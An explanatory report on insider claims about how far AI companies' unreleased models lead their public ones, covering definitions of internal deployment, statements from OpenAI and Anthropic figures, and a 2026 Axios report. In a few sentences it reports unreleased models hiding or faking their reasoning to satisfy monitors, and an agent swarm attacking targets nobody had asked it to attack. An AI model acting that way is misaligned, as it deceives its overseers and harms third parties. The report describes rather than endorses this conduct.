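# Insider claims about how far AI companies' internal models lead their public ones

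## What does it mean to say that an internal model leads a public one?

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually have a better model internally than the one they sell. Since 2023 their leaders, researchers and former staff, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic, have made conflicting statements about how much better it is. Some have described the unreleased models as barely ahead of the public ones, others as months ahead, and others as far more powerful. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also seems to be partly about words, since "internal", "released" and "ahead" each have more than one meaning, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

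A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. An insider is a current or former employee or leader of such a lab, named or anonymous. Outside testers and business partners sometimes see a model early, but they are not insiders, and their reports are a separate kind of evidence.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which a lab builds a model. The lab first collects and cleans a large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns from that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise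 bad ones, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they build a product around the model, for example by adding a chat interface and a filter for harmful requests, and offer it to customers. In practice the stages overlap. Along the way the lab saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, which its staff can run long before customers can.

Companies do use models internally before training has finished. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, quotes Anthropic's account of its staff using several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training, with more staff adopting the model over time. The period between first internal use and release usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari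 et al., 2026). OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it to the public, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4, and they cite GPT-5, which outside contractors tested for three weeks. This is weak evidence for the trend, because three weeks is how long one outside tester, the evaluation organisation METR, had access before launch. As they note, OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer.

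While customers use one model, the lab is already training the next, so the gap between internal and public models should narrow at each release and widen again as the successor improves. A release may not close the gap, because a lab can keep its best model internal and sell a smaller one distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected labs to do this because the large model costs too much to serve and because competitors could distil it themselves. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group, and the interviewees also named the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting as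 pressures in the other direction.

### Public, unreleased and in between

A public model is one that anyone can use, free or for a fee, on the date in question. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to subscribers and developers, is a current example. The definition includes a date because a model can become unavailable after its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes one announcement that the earlier Fable 5 was unavailable and another that it was back.

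An unreleased model is one that a company has but the public cannot use. For example, an experimental OpenAI model was unreleased when it reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Restricted release lies between the two, with a company giving access to chosen partners, customers or governments but not to the general public. For example, only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get the company's models with strong hacking skills without restrictions.

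Restricted and public models often differ in something other than how powerful they are. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, which pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology from Fable to less capable models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, the two score nearly the same, with 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one. In hacking or protein design, vetted users may be far ahead of ordinary customers without the company having trained a better model.

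### The dispute over "internal deployment"

The term "internal deployment" causes the most trouble. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses it to mean making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adopts nearly the same wording and adds that the system must be doing useful work, not just under development. Meta's safety framework has a similar definition. Pistillo, writing alone, applies the term both when the exclusivity is temporary, as when a lab uses a model for some months and then sells it, and when it lasts for the model's whole life.

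Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the lab's research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They reject the requirement that the model be used "exclusively" inside the lab, arguing that for most purposes it does not matter whether customers can use it too. If a model is writing the code that trains its successor, outsiders have reason to ask how much autonomy it has and who checks the results. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. Unreleased models raise a separate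 worry because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what they can do, and so how much harm a thief could do with them.

Some uses of a model count as internal deployment under one definition but not the other. If Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 to repair their training software while the model was on public sale, Charnock and colleagues would count this as internal deployment and Stix and colleagues would not. If a lab used an unreleased model only to draft letters for its personnel department, that would be internal deployment under the exclusive definition, but drafting letters is not one of the privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues reply that the second case will be rare, since a lab that has a model to itself will very probably use it for research.

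Delaney and colleagues use a third definition, in which "internal use" covers unreleased models and also public models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Kwon and Casper give examples. Labs keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system read private code or start training runs. Staff can also give a model more computing power to work on a task (a larger inference budget). A lab can therefore get more out of a model than its customers do, even without a newer model.

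The best definition of internal deployment depends on its purpose. Kwon and Casper are worried about laws whose obligations begin when a product reaches the market, and for that problem exclusivity is the right criterion. For weighing insiders' claims, it is more useful to ask separately whether the public has the model and what the company does with it, as Charnock and colleagues do. An employee who praises "the models we use internally" may be talking about one that is already on sale, in which case there is no lead. The restriction to privileged tasks is not needed here, because a model can be ahead of the public ones whatever it is used for. So internal deployment is best defined broadly, as the use of a model for the company's own work whether or not the public also has it, with "unreleased model" reserved for one that outsiders cannot use.

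### Why the size of the lead matters

Outsiders judge risks, write rules and plan defences largely from the models they can see. This picture is slightly out of date if the unreleased models are a few weeks ahead, but it may be badly wrong if they are far ahead. A defence that works against every public model could then fail against one that a thief or a rogue employee takes from a lab. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) gives the example of photorealistic images, which people can learn to distrust once they know that a model can produce them of any scene. People who don't know this are easier to fool. Regulators are not much better placed because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they cannot find out independently which internal systems exist or what these can do. Internal models may also already be doing AI research, which raises the prospect of recursive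 self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI models are used to build more capable ones. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. It also reported reaching its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The 3.1 figure does not separate unreleased models from public ones, and it measures effort rather than progress. But if a lab's best model speeds up the making of the next, a lead that is small today could grow, and outsiders would be slow to notice.

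### Four kinds of claim

Statements about the lead are of four kinds. The sentences below are invented, one for each.

- Time lead: "Our customers are about six months behind what we use in the office."
- Capability lead: "The model we are testing is far more powerful than anything you can buy."
- Parity with a rival's released model: "Our next model is roughly as good as the one our competitor launched last week."
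- Denial of a large lead: "We are not hiding some enormously better system from our users."

A time lead is the time between a capability existing inside a company and the public having a model of equal capability. Both the start and the end can be dated in more than one way. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The general public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after the February date. Even then, Anthropic kept some safeguards on Fable 5 that it lifted for users of its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, so for some kinds of work the lead had not ended. One could also count from before 24 February, since the capability presumably existed in some checkpoint before the staff at large could use it.

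A time lead also depends partly on when the company chooses to release the model. OpenAI spent its six months with GPT-4 on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement, and a less careful company might have released the same model sooner and had a shorter lead. If a model is still unreleased, a claim that it is "six months ahead" also relies on a forecast of its release date, and plans change. In April 2026 Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but two months later it was selling Fable 5.

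A capability lead is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public model on one date. It doesn't depend on a release date, so a speaker can claim a capability lead for a model that the company never plans to sell. The claim does need to specify which ability is being measured, and speakers who say "far more powerful" seldom do. An internal model might be far ahead of the public models at finding software flaws but only equal to them at drafting contracts. A time lead also doesn't convert simply into a capability lead, because a six-month lead means a larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly.

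Claims of parity are easy to misread. A speaker who says that the company's unreleased model matches a rival's public one may sound boastful but can be admitting that the company is behind. If the rival's model is the best one available to the public, the claim in effect means that the company has no lead over the public at large, even though its own customers may be using something much weaker. The claim also leaves open how good the rival's unreleased models are.

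An insider who denies that the lead is large implies an upper limit but gives no number, so the meaning of the denial depends mostly on what the speaker counts as large. Someone who considers six weeks negligible can deny a large lead in good faith while the company is running a model that will startle outsiders when it is released. The date also matters. A denial may be accurate the day after a major release but inaccurate three months later, when the successor is half trained.

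For these reasons, many statements that seem to conflict can be true together. "Six months ahead" and "no enormous lead" are compatible if models improved only modestly in those six months. One company's internal model may be "far more powerful" than its public one in a month when another company has nothing better than what it sells. Two insiders contradict each other outright only when they are talking about the same company, time and ability.

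## Which insiders have said that the lead is small?

Mira Murati made the clearest denial of a large lead in June 2024, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said that the capable models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Within the next seven months, Miles Brundage, a senior adviser who was about to leave OpenAI, made a similar claim about the size of the gap. In the same period, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, denied only that the company had already built some extraordinary system. That is a much weaker claim, since a company can be well ahead of its public models without having built such a system.

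### Mira Murati, June 2024

*OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, attributes Murati's remark to an interview with Fortune magazine. This was probably her on-stage interview with Michal Lev-Ram (Fortune, 2024) at the magazine's Most Powerful Women dinner in San Francisco on 11 June 2024, but Kopytoff's (2024) report on the evening for the magazine, *OpenAI’s Mira Murati fires back at Elon Musk*, does not include the remark. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a longer version, which differs from The Decoder's by a few words but has the same meaning.

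According to The Decoder, people were speculating at the time that OpenAI was developing advanced models in secret, had discussed their safety with governments, and knew more than it was telling the public. Murati's remark contradicts the first rumour, at least if the models were supposed to be far better than the public ones. It doesn't contradict the other two, since OpenAI could have been talking to governments about a model only slightly better than GPT-4, or about one it had not yet trained.

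Murati presented the small lead as a good thing. In the version that Willison quotes, she called it a "completely different trajectory" from how new technologies reached the world in the past. She said that people get an "intuitive sense for the capabilities and risks" by using models close to the labs' best, and can prepare for more advanced AI before it arrives. Elsewhere in the Fortune interview, Kopytoff reported, she said the biggest risk was that "stakeholders misunderstand the technology", which seems to reflect the same concern.

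This argument works only while the lead stays small, because experience with a public model is a poor guide to a much stronger one that nobody outside the lab has tried. Even with a small lead, if models improve quickly and the labs release them at once, everyone will have to adapt in a hurry, though the public will know about as much as the labs do. The argument is also a defence of OpenAI's own release policy, so Murati had some reason to stress how small the lead was.

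Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, took the remark as confirmation that making such models larger had stopped yielding much improvement, and accused OpenAI of bluffing. The Decoder concluded only that the public models were unlikely to improve much soon. That was a reasonable inference about the next several months, since OpenAI had only recently announced that it was starting to train new frontier models, and refining and testing a model often takes several months more.

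Marcus's conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a company that released every model on the day it was ready would have almost no lead even if progress were very rapid. Murati also wasn't predicting stagnation. Marcus reported in *GPT-5… now arriving Gate 8, Gate 9, Gate 10* that, in an interview with Dartmouth at about the same time, she spoke of "PhD-level" models arriving in about 18 months. Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were also still promising major advances, and Scott expected them that year. A small lead in June 2024 is compatible with all of these forecasts, because they were about models that OpenAI had not yet built.

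### Miles Brundage, October 2024

In his last week at OpenAI, Brundage published *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. In a section on subjects he hoped to study, he says in passing that "there isn't actually a large gap" between what the labs have and what the public can use. He wonders why people inside the industry, even so, find it easier to sense how powerful AI is becoming.

He was in a good position to know what OpenAI's unreleased models could do. He had worked there for more than six years, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In that last job he advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for increasingly capable systems. His teams had also started OpenAI's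 external testing programme and led the work on its first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But he wrote about "labs" in general, and he presumably knew much less about the other companies.

Unlike Murati, Brundage was not answering a rumour or trying to reassure anyone. In the same post, he warned that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready for AGI, that the world isn't either, and that policymakers need to act more urgently. A large hidden lead would have strengthened the case for acting urgently and explained why insiders felt more urgency than outsiders. Brundage instead treated the small gap as a known fact that made the difference in attitudes puzzling, and said he had a few hypotheses to explore.

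His puzzle complicates Murati's argument. She expected people to gain an intuitive sense of what AI can do by using models close to the frontier. Four months later, Brundage thought the public had such models, but that people outside the industry still found it harder than insiders did to grasp what was coming. Perhaps most of them had not used the best models much, or had used them only for easy tasks. Or perhaps insiders learn more from watching successive models improve than from using any one model. Either way, a small lead does not seem enough to keep the public well informed.

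Brundage thought there was some lead. He wrote that he would lose "some information about the state-of-the-art" by leaving the industry, though he thought there was plenty of public information to justify a sense of urgency.

Brundage also distinguished between what people can use for free and what they can use if they pay. He wrote that the two had briefly been the same apart from usage limits, because GPT-4o was both the best model a customer could pay for and available free. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so Murati was speaking during this period, and her comparison with what the public had "for free" was in effect a comparison with the best model on sale. By October, companies had started to compete by letting a model do more computing on each question for customers who paid more, and Brundage expected the gap between free and paid AI to grow. Murati's sentence would have been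 a bolder claim by then, because the free model was no longer the best one on sale. Brundage's own comparison was with what is "publicly available to use", which includes paid models.

### Noam Brown and Sam Altman, January 2025

The rumours of January 2025 went well beyond those around Murati's interview. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that people on X were claiming OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. OpenAI employees had helped start the rumour with teasers about the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

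A post by Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, explained how the rumour could be true. He argued that each reasoning model could produce data for training a better one, and suggested that OpenAI might have reached recursive self-improvement, with a coming model, o4 or o5, able to automate AI research. He offered this as an explanation for the new optimism among OpenAI's staff, and his evidence was mostly their mood and the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Similar evidence soon appeared in Fortune (2025), which quotes a news report that several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress.

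Brown, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, responded on X on Friday 17 January. He complained of "vague AI hype" and wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved and that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. There were also reports at the time that the major labs had hit a wall, but Brown said that there were good reasons for optimism, that o1 represented "a new scaling paradigm", and that OpenAI was still at an early stage of exploiting it. His statements are therefore consistent with a lead of almost any ordinary size.

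Altman then posted on Monday 20 January that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it". He said the company had "some very cool stuff" coming but told readers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

A month before Altman's post, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged having something better than its public models when it announced that it was testing o3, its next reasoning model, which ordinary customers could not yet use. The post is compatible with o3 being slightly better than the public models or a great deal better, so it does not establish that the public already had nearly the best there was. The "100x" does not indicate the size of the gap, because it has no unit and refers to the expectations of readers,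 some of whom were expecting AGI within weeks.

The denial of AGI is hard to interpret because people define the term differently. According to Nolan, Altman had also written on his blog that month that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it, but the two statements together suggest that the company thought it was close. Fortune was sceptical of Altman's dislike of hype, and pointed to one of his own posts from less than three weeks earlier.

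### An untraced post, and the other companies

An anonymous forum thread, *OpenAI staff member verifies that general users can access nearly cutting-edge AI*, cites a post attributed to an OpenAI employee in 2025 as confirmation that the public models are close to OpenAI's latest work. But the thread does not name the employee, quote the post or link to it. Without the exact words, readers can't tell whether the employee was describing all of OpenAI's models or only the ones used in a particular team, so the post should not count as evidence until someone finds the original.

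The thread's contributors do give a reason, independent of the missing post, to expect a small lead. Labs spend billions on training and can recover the money only by selling what they build, and a lab that sold second-rate models while its rivals advanced would lose its customers. One contributor guessed that internal advantages last weeks or months rather than years. The contributors describe the commercial pressure fairly, but they are anonymous outsiders, and a lab under that pressure could still sell a distilled model and keep the larger one.

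All four speakers whose words can be traced worked at OpenAI. Comparable public statements by named people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem rare, possibly because the rumours were mostly about OpenAI and staff elsewhere had less to deny. Their silence is not evidence that their companies had larger leads. Murati did refer to "the labs", but that is weak evidence that the other companies' leads were small.

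In May 2026, Buck and Anders estimated in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that the private information available inside an AI company was about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They reported that this was similar to the median view of the company staff Buck had asked. This second-hand report is the closest thing to an insider statement from 2026, but the estimate covers safety methods and company politics as well as models, so it does not measure the time lead.

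### Unnamed models and quick releases

Neither Murati nor Brundage gave a number. Both spoke after the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had used internally for six months, and any shorter lead may have seemed small to them.

They also did not say which internal models they had in mind. This matters for Murati's remark because OpenAI already had an early form of o1 when she spoke. Buck and Anders estimate that the company kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it in September 2024, and describe it as much better than earlier models in some areas. If Murati was thinking only of finished, general-purpose models, she could have left o1 out in good faith, but if she meant every model that OpenAI's researchers could run, her remark is harder to defend.

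Finally, Murati and Brundage made their statements while OpenAI was releasing models in quick succession. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a preview of o1 in September and the full version in December. They were therefore partly describing a release policy, which a company can change. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

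## Which insiders have said that the lead is large?

The strongest claim of a large lead came on 24 November 2026, when the news site Axios reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Named insiders have mostly made narrower claims: that an unreleased model was better at mathematics or hacking, that the company had better models but too few chips to offer them, or that its internal models were as good as a rival's. Several of these claims are compatible with a small lead, and the last is probably better evidence for a small lead than a large one.

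### OpenAI, July to late 2025

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. Wei said that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said this, but put the wait at "many months".

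Wei claimed a lead measured in time, although its end date was only a plan. The claimed lead also extended past the next release, since even GPT-5 would be worse at mathematics than a model OpenAI already had. Wei said the result came from general-purpose methods rather than special training for the contest, so the model may have been better at other things too, but he claimed a lead only in mathematics.

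Noam Brown, who had complained about vague hype in January, wrote that people who work at a frontier lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. He thought this case was different because the techniques were so new that the result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI. So the public heard about the model almost as soon as most of OpenAI's staff did, although people outside the company would have to wait months for anything similar. Google DeepMind also announced the same score two days later, with a version of Gemini that ordinary customers could not yet use.

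Altman made a broader claim in August, about a week after the release of GPT-5, at an on-the-record dinner with reporters in San Francisco. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the dinner. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", and he blamed a lack of computing capacity.

Altman was comparing unnamed models with GPT-5, the best model OpenAI had on sale, but by "better" he could have meant slightly or much better. The olympiad model was less than a month old and may well have been one of the unnamed models, so the two statements should not count as evidence of two separate leads.

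A shortage of chips can produce a lead without any secret breakthrough. OpenAI can let a few thousand employees use a model that would take far too much computing to offer on ChatGPT, which Altman called the fifth biggest website in the world. The better model could be a larger one, or the same one using more computing per answer, and the lead would shrink when OpenAI got more chips or found a more efficient way to run it. Altman also told the reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and a shortage of capacity was an argument for doing so.

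Soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Ashlee Vance in a podcast interview that OpenAI had internal models performing at the same level. Many people considered Gemini 3 better than anything OpenAI was selling. Chen said that OpenAI would release its internal models soon and could follow them with better ones.

Chen's claim implies that OpenAI's internal models led its public ones by roughly the difference between Gemini 3 and OpenAI's best public model. If the models he had in mind were the best OpenAI had, the company had no lead over what the public could use, since Gemini 3 was already available. OpenAI may have had stronger models that he chose not to mention, such as a successor to the olympiad model, but his words do not show this. As a research chief who wanted to reassure people that OpenAI had not fallen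 behind, he had little reason to leave out a much better model if he was free to talk about it.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Model 2, March to August 2026

Anthropic's first strong claim became public through an accidental data leak in March 2026, which revealed that the company was testing Mythos. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft blog post in which Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic also warned in the draft of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to give early access to organisations that could use Mythos to strengthen their own code.

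The claim is of a capability lead over every other model, including all of Anthropic's public ones. Read literally, it also covers other companies' unreleased models, but Anthropic could hardly have tested those. The claim is limited to cybersecurity and gives no number for "far ahead". It is still more specific than Altman's remark, because it names both the model and the ability.

Two weeks later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham said that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

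Graham estimated that rivals would release something similar in 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's lead over public models could be shorter than that, because the public could get such a model sooner if Anthropic sold one itself, as it did nine weeks later with Fable 5. Its lead over rivals' internal models may also have been much shorter, since Axios had reported that OpenAI and other large companies were already working on models with similar capabilities.

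In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic made a more modest claim about Model 2, the internal model it did not plan to release. According to Axios, the company said that Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but that the jump was not the same as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Staff were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data.

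Comparing the lead with an earlier jump is crude, but it is more informative than "better" or "far ahead" because outsiders can examine Opus 4.6 and the public Mythos-class models. The comparison suggests that in August Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, but by less than the gap between two of its recent generations. Anthropic was less confident than in its earlier risk reports, and it admitted that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If so, the company was probably relying heavily on what its staff noticed in their daily work, which is useful evidence but hard for anyone else to check.

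Anthropic also seems to have had an ordinary reason for keeping Model 2 internal. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. A company's decision not to release a model therefore does not by itself show that the company thinks the model is too powerful for the public.

### Anthropic's warnings about speed, June to November 2026

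During the same months, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published three warnings that AI was advancing too quickly. These warnings are mostly about the rate of progress, though readers could easily mistake them for claims about secret models.

The first was *When AI builds itself*, a report that Anthropic published on 4 June. Gordon Goldstein summarises it in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. The length of the tasks that models could reliably complete on their own was doubling about every four months.

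The figures Goldstein reports compare Anthropic with its own past, and none compares its internal models with its public ones. If task length kept doubling about every four months, an internal model four months ahead of the public ones could complete tasks about twice as long, but someone would first have to establish that the lead was four months.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

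Neither reason comes with a figure for the internal lead, and the two lengths of time in the argument refer to other things. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought that slowing down might give safety research an extra year or two.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He writes that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", meaning its lead over other companies. He again argues for slowing down without saying how large the gap is between Anthropic's internal and public models.

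But if Amodei is right about the acceleration, the same time lead would have meant a larger capability lead in November than in the spring.

### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) contains the only widely reported claim that both companies had a large, general lead at the same time. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the unreleased models were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

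Mills's sources said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that the companies were struggling to make them safe enough for release. They described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, which had made the models very hard, perhaps impossible, to control during internal testing. They also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning, or wrote out a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Mills reported that the internal models were not yet superintelligent, meaning that they did not far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

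Mills cited, as public evidence of the models' power, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced using an unreleased Claude, hundreds of mathematical problems that an OpenAI model solved, and the attack on Hugging Face.

The article does not give the lead in months, and it gives no test scores, names or version numbers for the internal models. It also does not identify the public models that the sources were comparing them with. Both companies had been releasing models quickly, so an internal model could be far more powerful than one released in the summer but only somewhat better than one released in November.

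Mills also does not say how many people made the claim about power. She attributes the doubts about safe release to the whole group of more than two dozen, but the words "far more powerful" only to "sources", which might mean all of them or a few. She does not break the sources down by company. Some of the people who described the debates worked at neither company, so they are not strictly insiders, although they may have heard about the models from people who are.

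The evidence that internal models are dangerous is more detailed than the evidence that they are powerful, and does not establish their power. A model that hides its reasoning could be unsafe to release even if it were only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Safety problems alone can also lengthen the time lead by delaying a release.

The article seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of Model 2, which was only a "noticeable improvement" three months earlier. But Brinton's LessWrong post *If it's not safe for the public* discusses a METR chart that includes a later "Model 4", which became available to most Anthropic employees in late September. The sources may have meant that model or a later one. They may also have used "far more powerful" for a difference that Anthropic would have described more cautiously in its report.

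#### What the companies replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security.

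In the replies that Mills quotes and summarises, neither company confirmed or denied having far more powerful models. The lack of a denial is a little surprising, because either company could have tried to calm the public by saying that the gap was small, as Murati did in 2024. But it is weak evidence, because companies often decline to discuss unreleased products and the spokespeople were responding to an article mainly about safety.

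#### The debate over keeping models internal

According to Mills, people at both companies and in the wider research community were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only. Some questioned whether the companies should train new models at all. One compromise was to keep the best models internal and offer outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Several employees doubted that their executives understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profits first.

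A week later, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, objected to internal-only models in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). He argued that a model too poorly controlled for the public is even more dangerous when a company uses it to build the next one. He proposed barring companies from using a model this way until it had been in public use for at least 90 days. His argument is strong if the worry is that the model itself will deceive people, but weaker if the worry is that hostile users will get help with a weapon, because a company can trust its own researchers more than it can trust everyone on the internet.

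Patel also expects the lead to grow, for reasons that don't depend on the anonymous sources. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks that contribute nothing to AI research, such as designing slides. As AI research speeds up, this work becomes a more harmful distraction for a company trying to stay ahead. Patel is an outsider making a forecast, and companies still need revenue from customers, but his argument explains how two companies that used to release their best models within months might gain the sort of lead that Mills's sources described.

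### Former staff

Former employees can sometimes speak more freely than current ones, but the best-known of them have written mainly about the dangers of AI and the speed of its progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs a hedge fund, sent his investors a letter dated 24 November 2026, the day of the Axios article. In it he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (2026).

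*AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter that AI agents at Anthropic were doing 19 hours of work for every hour a human researcher worked, and that about three years of progress would happen in 2027. These are claims about how much Anthropic uses AI and how fast AI will improve. They don't give the size of the lead, and Aschenbrenner has never worked at Anthropic, so they aren't an insider's account of its models.

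Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, came closer to the subject in *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with several colleagues in April 2025. In it, a fictional company keeps its best models for its own research and sells weaker ones to the public. Kokotajlo presented this as a forecast of how a large lead could arise, not as a description of what OpenAI already had. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has written a good deal about how companies test their models but does not seem to have published an estimate of the lead either.

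The statements that do bear on the size of a lead are these:

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Wei and Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2025 | No release of olympiad-level mathematics for "several" or "many" months | Months, as a plan | OpenAI's public models and the coming GPT-5 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2025 | Better models exist, but capacity is too short to offer them | None | GPT-5 |
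| Mark Chen, OpenAI | Late 2025 | Internal models perform as well as a rival's | Parity | Google's Gemini 3 |
| Anthropic, leaked draft | March 2026 | Mythos is far ahead in cybersecurity | None | Every other AI model |
| Logan Graham, Anthropic | April 2026 | Rivals will release similar models in 6 to 18 months | Months, as a forecast | Rivals' future releases |
| Anthropic, risk report | August 2026 | Model 2 is noticeably better at many internal tasks | Smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos | Earlier Anthropic models |
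| Anonymous sources, quoted by Mills | November 2026 | Both companies' unreleased models are "far more powerful" | None | Each company's public models, unnamed |

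## In what units can a lead be measured?

Insiders who put a number on a lead usually give it in months, as Alexander Wei did for OpenAI's olympiad model and Logan Graham did for Mythos. But the meaning of "three months ahead" depends on five choices: which internal system to use, which public model to compare it with, when to start measuring, which task the two models must be equally good at, and whether a release to selected partners ends the lead. Speakers seldom mention any of these choices, and the same lead can accurately be described as one month or eight depending on which they make.

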